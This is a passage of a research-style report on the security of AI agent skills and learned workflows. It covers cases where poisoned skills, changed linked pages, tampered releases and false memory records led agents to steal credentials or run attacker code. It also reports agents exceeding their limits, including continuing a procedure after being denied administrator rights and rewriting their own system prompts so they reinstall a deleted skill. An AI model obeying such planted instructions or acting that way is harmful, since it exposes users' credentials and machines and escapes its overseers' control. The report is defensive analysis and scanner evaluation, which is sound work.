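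A download is also only the first step of an attack. In ClawHavoc, a person or an agent still had to carry out the prerequisite, and with other skills the agent has to reach the planted step and act on it. The counts in the table don't measure how many people's agents reached that stage.

A skill's risk also depends on its popularity. Snyk announced that any skill installed in the previous month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That figure would be accurate only if people chose skills at random from everything ClawHub had hosted. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, although that is a different registry and an attacker could push a skill up the rankings.

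Registries remove many malicious skills once somebody reports them. After Liu and colleagues disclosed their findings, 93.6% were gone within 30 days. But deleting a listing doesn't repair the computers of people who have already installed the skill. Some early ClawHub skills posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled job on the user's machine. Unit 42 found that this job kept the connection to the attacker open even after the user removed the skill.

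## Workflows changed after they were approved

A saved workflow can change after somebody has checked it. If an office approves its expense workflow in March, an agent running it in June will follow whatever text is in the folder then.

Programmers call this kind of fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the pattern as "checked once, trusted forever". It includes skills as an example, because an installer can check a package's signature once and rely on that result every time the agent runs the skill.

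*Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces the problem to approval being tied to a skill's identity rather than to one version of its content. The user agrees to a description, and perhaps to the text they read that day, but the approval still applies if someone later changes the text. Some programs are stricter. For example, goose asks the user again when a recipe changes.

Even that covers only part of what the agent follows, because a workflow may also use instructions from outside pages. A reviewer sees the workflow's text at the time of approval, and sees the outside pages only if they open the links. On a later run, the agent follows the current versions of both. A program that asks for approval again whenever the workflow's text has changed won't detect a change to those pages.

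### When the publisher changes the skill

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack that began in July 2026, when somebody copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it on GitHub under a nearly identical name. The copied skills first showed installs on skills.sh on 5 July, when their files still matched the genuine ones. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide in seven places. An agent following the guide would download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, then sent them to the attacker's server.

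The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started, so many ordinary runs would have shown nothing wrong.

The attackers seem to have waited less time for downloads to accumulate than The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* suggests in emphasising their patience. The skills were harmless on the site for six days before the attackers changed them. On 11 July, the site's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them. Six days at that rate would give about 280,000 installs, but the family's total had passed 1.7 million by the start of August. Most of the installs therefore probably came after the change, from people who were not updating a skill they already had but installing a malicious one that had risen in the rankings while it was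 harmless.

The 1.7 million figure is the total number of installs across a family of related skills, and Zenity Labs doesn't know how many users installed them. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs, almost exactly a sixth of the total for six skills, which suggests that most installations added all six at once. Several skills later had nearly 300,000 installs each. That may be closer to the number of separate installations, but it isn't a count of victims.

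The same attacker put related malware into two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days, until Zenity Labs reported them and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours. The comparison isn't firm, because there were only two packages and they contained the stealing program itself, whereas the skills contained directions for fetching it. Downloads of both packages continued after detection, until 26 July.

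Users who already have a clean copy are at risk when they update, and some let an agent decide when to do that. One ClawHub skill can update the agent and all its installed skills every day, so a user who approves it in effect approves every future version of them. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tested this skill with a request that mentioned Linux compatibility. The agent treated the request as approval for the full procedure and continued with parts of the job for several minutes after the machine denied it administrator rights.

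### When a linked page changes

The publisher of money-radar, the financial-advice skill on ClawHub, could change its recommendations by editing a website. The security company AIR showed in June 2026 that the same method can make agents run new code. AIR presented its demonstration skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared with the repository's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

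For setup, the skill sent the agent to a documentation page on a domain that AIR owned. The link initially led to the real Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and those connected to skills.sh passed the skill because they examined only the submitted files. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that had the agent download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

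AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the addresses the script sent back, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. In the same write-up, AIR promoted a managed skill marketplace it was about to launch. The Hacker News advises scepticism about the figures but considers the method sound, since others had already demonstrated the blind spot. Anthropic's documentation also warns that content at an outside address can change after somebody has vetted a skill.

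Other parts of AIR's account are easier to check. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) followed the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available in September.

The same thing can happen to a skill with an honest author. If the author links to a website and the domain later lapses, anyone can register it and decide what the agent reads there, without access to the skill, its author's account or the registry. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR found 925 live skills relying on dead links, registered the addresses, and took control of roughly 134,000 agents. Sequoia is an investor in AIR, so this count warrants the same caution as the 26,000 figure.

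### When someone tampers with a trusted source

In July 2025 an outsider added malicious code to an official release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the system that built the extension had a GitHub access token with excessive permissions, which the outsider used to put code into the project's public repository. Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which users received from the correct publisher under the correct name.

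404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* revealed that the addition included an instruction for an AI agent to wipe the user's computer. Amazon distributed this instruction without having approved it. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, and the error may have been deliberate. According to SC Media, the hacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security.

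The extension is a program, not a saved workflow, but a skill published from a code repository could reach its users the same way. The case also shows why refusing all updates is a poor defence. It would have protected users who were still on the previous version, but it would have left the malicious code in place for anyone already on 1.84.0, because the fix came in version 1.85.0.

A flaw in the coding agent Cursor, also from July 2025, let an attacker change a command after the user had approved it. A project can include a configuration file that names tools and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a tool the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu of the security company Check Point found that Cursor then remembered only the tool's name. In *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), they describe getting approval for a harmless command and then replacing it with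 one that gave them control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command each time the user opened the project, without asking again.

MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, confirms how it works and rates its severity 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project, or some way to write files on the victim's computer. That limits the attack mostly to colleagues, contributors and people who have taken over their accounts. An assessment attached to the record in August 2025 listed no exploitation.

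Cursor released a fix 13 days after Charikov and colleagues reported the problem. It now asks for approval after any change to the configuration, even an added space. Because each approval covers only specific content, the same approach would also reveal an edit to a shared expense workflow. However, users will probably get many requests about trivial edits and may learn to accept them without reading.

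### What remains after removal

After the Paperclip takedown, TechRadar reported that users still had to remove the installed skills themselves. Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions might also remain in other repositories and skill collections. After withdrawing version 1.84.0, AWS also had to ask users to replace existing installations and any modified copies.

Deleting a skill's folder doesn't remove lines that the skill has added to CLAUDE.md or the agent's other standing instructions. The Next Web describes one skill that Zenity found, which had the agent rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with an imitation. Cleaning up such a machine means repairing the standing instructions as well as deleting the skill, or the agent may reinstall it.

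An agent can also rebuild a deleted skill from leftovers, such as old transcripts, memory entries and archived files. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare this to Android apps that leave usable data behind after they are uninstalled. In their benchmark, all 88 attempts to restore a skill succeeded when only its visible entry had been removed. When the researchers also cleaned several kinds of storage and blocked risky attempts to save the recovered material in a lasting or callable form, 10 attempts succeeded. They built each case around a workable route from the leftovers to the skill, so the initial 100% success rate doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use.

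Deleting poisoned records may not be enough, because a service may already have turned them into new skills. In *SkillJack* (2026), skills derived from such records triggered the harmful behaviour in 40% of 25 tasks, and still did in 32% after the researchers deleted the records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that a repair has to extend to whatever was derived from the bad source, wherever it is now stored.

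| What may remain | Why removing the listing misses it | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Installed skill folders | They are on users' computers | Search personal and project folders, then delete every copy |
| Copies in other repositories | Other people control them | Search for the distinctive text as well as the skill's name |
| Lines in the agent's standing instructions | The harness loads them without the skill | Compare the files with a version from before the installation |
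| Memory entries, transcripts and derived workflows | The agent can reuse them or rebuild the skill | Trace what the agent wrote after the first run and remove what came from the skill |
| Scheduled jobs and installed programs | They can run without the agent | Remove them, or rebuild the machine if its state is uncertain |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker already has copies | Cancel them and issue new ones |

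Zenity Labs recommends treating both the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If someone only installed or used the skill, the first step is to investigate, and to replace any credentials the agent could access unless the evidence shows that the program didn't run. An office therefore needs records of what its agent did, which a folder listing won't provide.

### Workflows that need live instructions

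Some workflows need to read information that changes. Suppose the office pays expenses in several currencies and has to follow current tax guidance on meals. An exchange rate is just a number, so the workflow can reject one outside a plausible range. The tax guidance is harder to restrict, because the agent has to read it and change how it handles claims.

Software documentation is harder still, since much of it consists of instructions to carry out. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written every instruction in AIR's setup section. Software that changes often needs current documentation, and most people would rather not hear about each installation step. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have to know where Google keeps the real pages to notice.

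Fetching outside instructions therefore doesn't prove that a skill is poisoned. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that draw instructions from sources nobody has verified, SiliconANGLE reports. Many of the developers presumably just wanted to avoid outdated advice. AIR's skill was poisoned even while its link led to genuine documentation, because AIR had chosen the address so it could replace the page later. A skill whose developer added the link in good faith becomes dangerous only if an attacker takes over the page.

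When users approve a workflow that tells an agent to read a web page, they are also trusting whoever controls that page and whatever they later write there. This can be reasonable. A company that runs Google's software already depends on Google, so letting its agent read documentation on Google's site adds little risk. But a page on an unfamiliar domain gives another party influence over the agent.

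The office can let the guidance change while keeping the agent's permissions fixed. The agent could read the tax page and flag claims, but it would need a person's approval to install software, change the payment recipient or raise the 100-dollar limit. AIR's skill instead authorised installation in advance and discouraged the agent from asking the user questions. A confirmation request would have given that user a chance to refuse, although a marketer might not know whether the script was necessary. Even with fixed permissions, if somebody put a false rule on the tax page, the agent could recommend the wrong meals for payment without exceeding its permissions.

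## Workflows that agents write from experience

An agent or a service can write a learned workflow from trajectories, the records of earlier runs. This spares people from writing instructions, but anyone who can influence the runs or their records can also influence the workflow.

### From finished jobs to a procedure

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of the method for agents that use websites. A language model reads one or more trajectories and picks out routines that are likely to recur. It replaces job-specific details with blanks, so "dry cat food" becomes a blank for a product name. The resulting workflow has a short description and a series of steps, and it goes into the agent's memory, usually the system prompt or another part of the main prompt.

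If nobody has supplied good examples, the agent learns from its own attempts. A second model reviews the attempts, and only those it judges successful become workflows. New workflows can include old ones. For example, one agent learned to find a place by its name, then reused those steps in a longer workflow for looking up the place's zip code.

On WebArena, a test with 812 tasks on five websites, GPT-4 with learned workflows completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human help. An agent with 14 workflows written by human experts completed 33.0%.

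The second model checks only whether the task succeeded, so an expense run that pays everyone correctly but also leaks the payment file could pass. A learned workflow can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose an agent learns the office's expense workflow from four Fridays on which every claim was below 100 dollars. It never needed to ask a manager, so the workflow it writes may have no approval step.

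*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that *Agent Workflow Memory* learns only from successes. Later systems such as ReasoningBank also learn from failures, so an attacker can falsify records of failures as well as successes.

### Pooling records from many users

The SkillClaw system improves skills using sessions from many people. A language model called the evolver groups the sessions by skill and compares each group with that skill's current text. It then revises the skill, creates a new one or makes no change, and SkillClaw sends accepted changes to all users. Another system, Trace2Skill, analyses successful and failed runs separately before merging the lessons into a skill.

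Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, tested whether a contributor could get a chosen behaviour into such a skill without editing it. The attacker can read the current skill and submit a few records, but can't see other people's records or the evolver's instructions. Each false record describes an ordinary spreadsheet task and makes the unwanted step look like the reason the task succeeded or, for a system that learns from failures, makes the step's absence look like the reason it failed. Because the evolver might treat a single record as an accident, the attacker repeats the step across several different tasks.

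With three false records in a batch of 30, the behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%) on SkillClaw and 369 of 600 (61.5%) on Trace2Skill. A single false record succeeded much less often. Adding honest records did little to prevent the attack, since three false records in a batch of 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials.

The behaviours included harmless test versions of sending out credentials and switching off security checks. Chen and colleagues checked only whether the behaviour appeared in the skill's text, and no agent carried it out. They also disabled two optional SkillClaw checks, one on the quality of sessions and one on the finished skill. A service that uses those checks might be harder to poison, although neither check establishes whether a record's source is trustworthy.

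### False records of past success

Some agents store the raw records of past tasks. For a new task, they retrieve the most similar past successes and imitate them, so a false record can serve as a procedure without anyone turning it into a skill.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a documentation file that the agent reads during its work. Code in the file makes the agent build a memory store containing 100 ordinary records and 10 false ones. The false records present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven practice. The store stays on disk, so later sessions use it too.

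The agent searches this store for both similar wording and similar meaning and uses the results of both searches, so a false record only has to rank highly in one of them. Across 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were false, although false records made up only 9% of the store.

Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the test requests, which may have made matches more likely. They measured only retrieval and don't report how often the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, though their paper describes it as doing so. The attack also works only on agents that run code they find in documentation. An attacker who can get an agent to run such code could cause harm immediately, so the main advantage of using the memory is that the effect lasts.

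In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a version that doesn't require the agent to run any code. They call it false precedent insertion. A document contains text that looks like the log of a finished job, and the agent reads it during another task and decides by itself that the information is worth remembering.

### Injected actions that become steps

Dash and colleagues also tested attacks on agents that write their own skills. In one example, a file describes how somebody set up a data pipeline, including a step that fetched the pipeline's settings from an address the attacker controls. If the agent stores this as a past job, it has a false precedent. If it then writes a skill from the job, the skill will include that step, and the agent will load the skill whenever a similar task comes up.

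The team built a benchmark of 3,240 cases covering six kinds of memory attack and ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They first measured how often the agent stored the attacker's content, and then how often stored content affected the agent's behaviour in a later session. The last column below is the product of the two rates.

| Attack | Agent | Stored | Affected a later session, if stored | Both |
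|---|---|---|---|---|
| False precedent | OpenClaw | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% |
| False precedent | Hermes | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Planted step in a new skill | Hermes | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

OpenClaw has no figure for the third attack because it didn't write skills from its own runs. Hermes was more vulnerable to false precedents partly because it saves information more readily. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads stored memories only when the agent searches for them. The tests used default settings, so they presumably left out Hermes's optional approval step for new skills.

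These rates come from a single model. In some cases the researchers gave the agent the malicious text directly, labelled as outside data, instead of having it find the text. The rate for later sessions also includes answers that merely reflected the attacker's instruction, so it overstates how often the agent took a harmful action.

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt-injection defences. The best one, PromptArmor, had a false-alarm rate of only 1%. It caught 84.44% of the attacks with recognisable signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.50% of those written as ordinary facts, job records or procedures. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

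A planted step may become harder to remove over time. Hermes revises its skills after using them, and Dash and colleagues argue that it treats any step that ran without an error as validated. Later steps may then depend on the planted one. This seems plausible, but their benchmark includes only one later session, so it doesn't test this.

Newer models are also vulnerable to memory attacks. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, using four memory systems. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. In 50.3% of all cases, the agent later recalled it, acted on it and caused the harm specified for that case. The benchmark covers many kinds of memory, including preferences and facts, so these rates aren't specific to learned workflows.

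One of its examples resembles the office's expense job. A supplier's document contains a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. *MemSecBench* also tested whether the agent could repair its memory. The agent removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the required good memories in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) found that a protective prompt gave limited help once a malicious rule was in memory.

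### Bad lessons from good runs

An attacker may be able to poison a workflow using only accurate records of harmless runs. Suppose someone selects the runs from 15 Fridays when no claim exceeded 100 dollars and the agent correctly sent the payment file without asking a manager. A service that summarises these runs might write "send the payment file without asking a manager". This accurately describes all 15 runs, but it is the wrong procedure when someone submits a 640-dollar hotel bill.

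*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of overgeneralisation into an attack. The attacker picks successful runs in which a particular behaviour was appropriate and affected the result, drawing them from several kinds of task so that the behaviour looks generally useful. The attacker then adds notes crediting the behaviour for the success. The system that writes the skill tends to keep the behaviour but drop the conditions under which it was appropriate.

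The test used the model deepseek-v4-flash, with 15 successful runs for each skill and two systems for turning runs into skills. The attack success rates below count failures of the kind the behaviour was meant to cause.

| Task | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (HANS) | 73.68% | 71.05% |
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same (PAWS) | 17.86% | 95.71% |
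| Writing data-analysis code (DS1000) | 30.56% | 36.64% |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest of the six figures, 95.71%, but their average is about 54%. In the highest case, the poisoned skill reduced the model's accuracy from 78.57% to 3.81%. The success rate there rose from 23.50% with five runs to 73.50% with ten.

This attacker has more control than the one in Chen and colleagues' SkillClaw tests, who supplied three of 30 records. This one chooses the runs, apparently all 15, and can add notes. The notes were essential in some tests. With AutoSkill, the full attack reduced accuracy on the sentence-inference task to 24%, but without the notes accuracy was 96%. A service could block part of this attack by ignoring contributors' explanations of why a run succeeded. That wouldn't have helped much with the coding task, where accuracy was 44.05% with the notes and 45.24% without.

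Chen and colleagues had reported a 61.5% success rate for their method on Trace2Skill, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it nine times in a preliminary study, Trace2Skill rejected every attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, however, the same method had a 93.55% success rate on the PAWS task with Trace2Skill. The studies used different models and target behaviours and measured success differently. Results this far apart suggest that none of these rates is a good estimate for learned workflows in general.

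### How edits to a shared workflow affect agents

Li and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker changes a workflow that a service has written and stored. They used three models, LongChat-13B, LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four benchmarks. MathQA and MATH contain maths problems, MBPP contains short programming tasks, and FEVER tests fact-checking. A fifth set mixed all four. The team produced trajectories from 1,000 samples per benchmark and derived workflows from those trajectories. They then applied the four edits (deletion, insertion, modification and reordering) and compared the agents' accuracy before and after.

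The largest drop occurred when LongChat-13B used reordered workflows on MathQA. Its accuracy fell from 83.53% to 10.37%. The attack success rate is the share of previously solved tasks that the agent now gets wrong:

1 − 10.37 / 83.53 = 0.876, or 87.6%

This calculation assumes that the altered workflow didn't help the agent solve any new tasks. The next table shows the published success rates averaged over all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

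| Edit | Mean attack success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 79.8% | 67.64% | 90.12% |
| Reordering | 74.9% | 50.54% | 88.73% |
| Insertion | 74.7% | 59.05% | 85.59% |
| Modification | 69.7% | 52.33% | 92.44% |

The paper's text describes modification (which it also calls substitution) and insertion as the most damaging edits, but in its results deletion does the most damage and modification the least. The abstract gives 90.12% as the highest success rate, but one modification result is 92.44%.

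At least one published rate must be wrong. Insertion reduced LongChat-13B's accuracy on FEVER from 61.07% to 13.62%, so the agent must have failed at least 77.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. The paper gives 73.91%, which is also its figure for MathQA. That figure fits the MathQA accuracies, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row. Recalculating all the rates from the accuracies lowers the average for deletion to about 77%, which is still the highest.

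The ranking may not hold for office work. Removing a necessary step from a maths problem usually makes the answer wrong, but an expense workflow that skips the manager's approval would still produce a correct payment file.

### Checking workflows against signed runs

Li and colleagues' defence keeps the original trajectories as evidence for the workflow. It has five steps:

1. Each agent signs its trajectories before uploading them. The signature shows which agent submitted a trajectory and whether anyone has changed it since.
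2. The service compares trajectories for the same task and removes those with inconsistent outcomes or unusual content. It gives less weight to agents that repeatedly submit suspicious ones.
3. The service derives workflows from the remaining trajectories and stores both.
4. Before an agent carries out a step, it fetches K trajectories related to that step and checks their signatures. It then checks whether the step and its position in the workflow match what happened in those runs.
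5. The agent continues only if the step passes and stops if it fails.

Fixed rules check the order of steps and whether their results fit the recorded runs. A language model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests, judges whether each step means the same as what the earlier agents did. The share of trajectories that support the step is

α = number of supporting trajectories / K

The agent accepts the step if it satisfies the fixed rules and α is above a threshold, α₀. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.6, at least seven of ten trajectories would have to support the step.

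A workflow with branches could require a lot of evidence, because each trajectory covers only one route through it. The agent therefore fetches evidence only as far as the next branch, then fetches more for the branch it chooses. This saves time, but the agent may already have carried out earlier steps when a later one fails. In the expense job, stopping after the payment file has gone to accounts might be too late.

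The fixed rules may not catch a deleted step. If someone removes the manager's approval, the workflow goes directly from comparing the amounts to sending the payment file. Payment also came after comparison in the honest runs, so the workflow could still satisfy the order rule as Li and colleagues describe it. The language model would have to detect that the approval in the runs is missing from the workflow, and its instructions do include looking for missing steps.

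The defence detected 79.97% of altered workflows on average, though a second set of results in the paper gives 77.5% for the same verifier. A language model that judged the workflow without any trajectories detected only 47%, which supports the idea that a reviewer needs something outside the file to compare it with.

Detection improved as K rose from 1 to 10 and then levelled off, because extra trajectories mostly resembled those the agent already had. Detecting deletions and modifications took fewer trajectories than detecting insertions and reorderings.

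The defence also rejected 14.6% of sound workflows. In a repository of 10,000 workflows, 100 of them altered, it would catch about 80 of the altered ones. It would also reject about 1,440 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about one in 19 rejected workflows would have been altered. Someone would have to check the rejected workflows, or the office would lose many sound ones.

The evidence for the filtering in step 2 is weaker. Li and colleagues tested it on a set of trajectories that were 90% valid and 10% bad. Its average accuracy was 92.78%, but a filter that accepted everything would have scored 90%. On MBPP its accuracy was 89.37%, slightly worse than that.

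With Qwen2.5-7B, checking increased the time per task by 14% on average. A fact-checking task took 8.04 seconds instead of 6.95. Workflows with two to six branching points took much longer to check, up to 887 seconds. Fetching evidence only for the chosen path reduced the checking time by 71% on average, but checking still took up to 382 seconds. A six-minute check would be acceptable for a weekly expense run, but probably not when someone is waiting for the assistant to respond.

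### Where the signed-run defence may fail

The experiments used small, older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A stronger model might notice that a maths workflow makes no sense and solve the problem its own way. Li and colleagues didn't report how the agents performed with no workflow, so it's hard to tell how much they depended on one. The experiments measured lost accuracy, so they don't show how well the defence detects theft or sabotage in a workflow that still gives the right answer.

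The defence assumes that most of the trajectories behind any workflow come from honest agents. Chen and colleagues needed only three false records in 30 to get a behaviour into a skill. Li and colleagues' check might miss this, because the agent compares the planted step with only a small selection of related records, which could consist largely of the attacker's three. If it used all 30 records, only a tenth would support the step.

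The evidence also comes from the repository, which Li and colleagues assume an attacker may control. The attacker can't alter a signed trajectory without invalidating the signature, but might be able to leave out honest trajectories that contradict the workflow. Li and colleagues exclude the worst case by assuming that the honest majority remains.

A valid signature also doesn't mean that a run was safe or that it teaches the right lesson. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who only submits tasks. The agent produces the misleading trajectories itself by performing those tasks, so it could give them valid signatures. Srivastava and He propose, but haven't tested, a similar protection for memory, in which an agent signs its own successful runs and ignores records without its signature. This protection should exclude false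 records from a documentation file, but the agent would still sign a run in which it had carried out an injected step if the job succeeded.

The runs from the 15 Fridays with only small claims would also pass. The office's own agent recorded them, nobody has changed them, and all 15 match every step of the workflow that leaves out a manager's approval.

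## Reviewing workflows: people, scanners and trial runs

A workflow that leaves out the manager's approval is consistent with all 15 of those Friday runs, but an employee who knows the office's rules would probably ask why the approval was missing. Human reviewers can use knowledge that isn't in the file or in any record, but they are slow and miss things, so registries rely mostly on programs.

### How to read a workflow

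A reviewer can check a saved workflow in five steps:

1. Read the raw file in a plain-text editor, along with every script and document it refers to.
2. Display any invisible characters.
3. List every command, outside address and credential the workflow uses, and match each one to a part of the job.
4. Compare the file line by line with the last approved version.
5. Ask which expected step is missing.

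The raw file matters because a web page that formats a skill for display can omit comments that the model still receives. In the third step, the untampered expense workflow needs only the receipts folder, a way to reach the manager and the address of the accounts department. Anything else on the list needs an explanation. The last step works better if the reviewer writes down the expected steps before opening the file, because a tidy four-line procedure looks complete even when a step is missing.

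The table applies the last three steps to the four altered versions of the expense workflow.

| Altered version | List of commands and addresses | Comparison with the approved version | Search for a missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment file also goes to an outsider | An address the job doesn't need | One new line | Nothing missing |
| No manager's approval | No contact with the manager, which is easy to overlook | One deleted line | The approval |
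| Limit raised to 1,000 dollars | Nothing unusual | One changed number | Nothing missing |
| Payment before approval | Nothing unusual | Two lines in a different order | Nothing missing, but the order is wrong |

The comparison exposes all four edits, provided the approved version was sound. For a newly downloaded workflow, the reviewer has to use the office's written policy instead.

### Invisible characters

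Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many that don't show on the screen. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026) lists examples such as zero-width spaces and text-direction controls, and warns that attackers can use them to get past both visual inspection and basic automatic checks. One largely obsolete block of Unicode has invisible counterparts of the ordinary keyboard characters. Microsoft explains that people can't see these characters, but a language model that receives the raw text can read them.

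A program can find them easily. Microsoft's first detector for email flagged every message with a character from that block, and it kept flagging legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which contain such characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, the remaining matches came mostly from security systems and researchers. An expense workflow in English has no use for these characters, so a reviewer who finds any should reject the file or ask the author to explain them. (A file in Arabic or Hebrew may have good reason to contain direction controls.)

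Microsoft also advises removing invisible characters before searching a text for suspicious words, because such a character inside a word can prevent a match. The program should still report what it removed, since an attempt to hide something is itself suspicious.

However, most reviews will depend on visible text. Few of the malicious skills that VirusTotal analysed hid their instructions, and hiding them seems to make an attack less reliable. When Guo and colleagues built their benchmark, 62.5% of the candidates with hidden instructions worked, compared with 89.7% of those in which the whole skill was written around the attack.

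### How accurate human reviewers are

No published study seems to have measured how accurately people review skills or saved workflows. The closest is *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), which gave 15 people README files, the documents that introduce a software project, containing planted instructions. The participants worked in computing, engineering and related fields, and all had used such files before. They filled in 45 questionnaires, and nobody identified the planted instructions as suspicious.

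The researchers asked the participants to judge how clear the files were, to see what people notice without a warning. The result therefore applies better to a user who skims a SKILL.md file before installing it than to someone doing a security review. With only 15 participants, the true detection rate among such readers could also be well above zero, perhaps as high as 18%.

Trained reviewers may do much better, but there is little evidence. Two security researchers checked 300 of the generated skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark and agreed on every one. They had each skill's proposed label and a record of what it had done in a sandbox, so their agreement doesn't show how well they would have done with the file alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether a procedure like the five steps above improves detection.

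### Signatures and fixed rules

The oldest automatic method checks files against known malware and web addresses against lists of malicious ones. VirusTotal combines about 70 services that do this. In Guo and colleagues' test, it flagged only 4 of 4,000 benign skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real registries. Most of them delivered conventional malware, and it recognised 99.3% of those. It recognised only 9.1% of the 33 skills that stole credentials in other ways. Signature matching can't detect a harmful step written only as an ordinary sentence, so it would pass all four altered expense workflows.

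Static rules flag suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, without running any code themselves. They are fast; the rule-based program in *SkillsMetric* scored 142 skill files a second. But a match doesn't show what the pattern is for. On one ClawHub review page, a rule had flagged a skill that teaches agents to recognise malicious instructions, because the skill quoted examples of them.

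Counting alerts doesn't help much in identifying malicious skills either. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. One large set of general malware rules averaged 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one.

Results for the same product can differ widely between studies. With rules only, Cisco's skill scanner caught 35.6% of malicious skills and flagged 9.6% of benign ones in Guo and colleagues' test. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, it caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of benign ones. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it triggered even one alert, which may account for part of the gap.

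In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the static version of Cisco's scanner on 622 of the 703 real skills and report that it caught 98.6%. Guo and colleagues' results on the full 703 imply a rate below 23% for the scanner's rules alone, but they measured 98.2% with its optional language model switched on. Ji and colleagues may have left that model on too, since they list several thousand tokens of model use per skill for their static version. A detection rate therefore means little without the exact scanner settings and the set of skills tested.

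### A language model as judge

A language model can read a skill's text and scripts together and judge whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. In Guo and colleagues' test, scanners that did this caught far more malicious skills than those that relied on rules or signatures, but also raised many more false alarms.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
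| VirusTotal | Signatures and reputation | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Static rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | Static rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, full version | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

Sentry's full version scored 97.6% on prompt-injection attacks in the paper's detailed results, although the abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing on them. Other scanners had trouble with these attacks. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of the skills that make an agent put biased or false content in its answers, and Cisco's scanner with its model caught 32.1%. Honest skills also tell an agent what role to take and how to write its answers, so the judge has to decide whether those instructions serve the user.

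Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, including four that skill registries use, on 1,147 skills. The best of those four missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. In some of the misses, a detector recognised the malicious behaviour but then underrated its severity or dismissed the finding during its own review.

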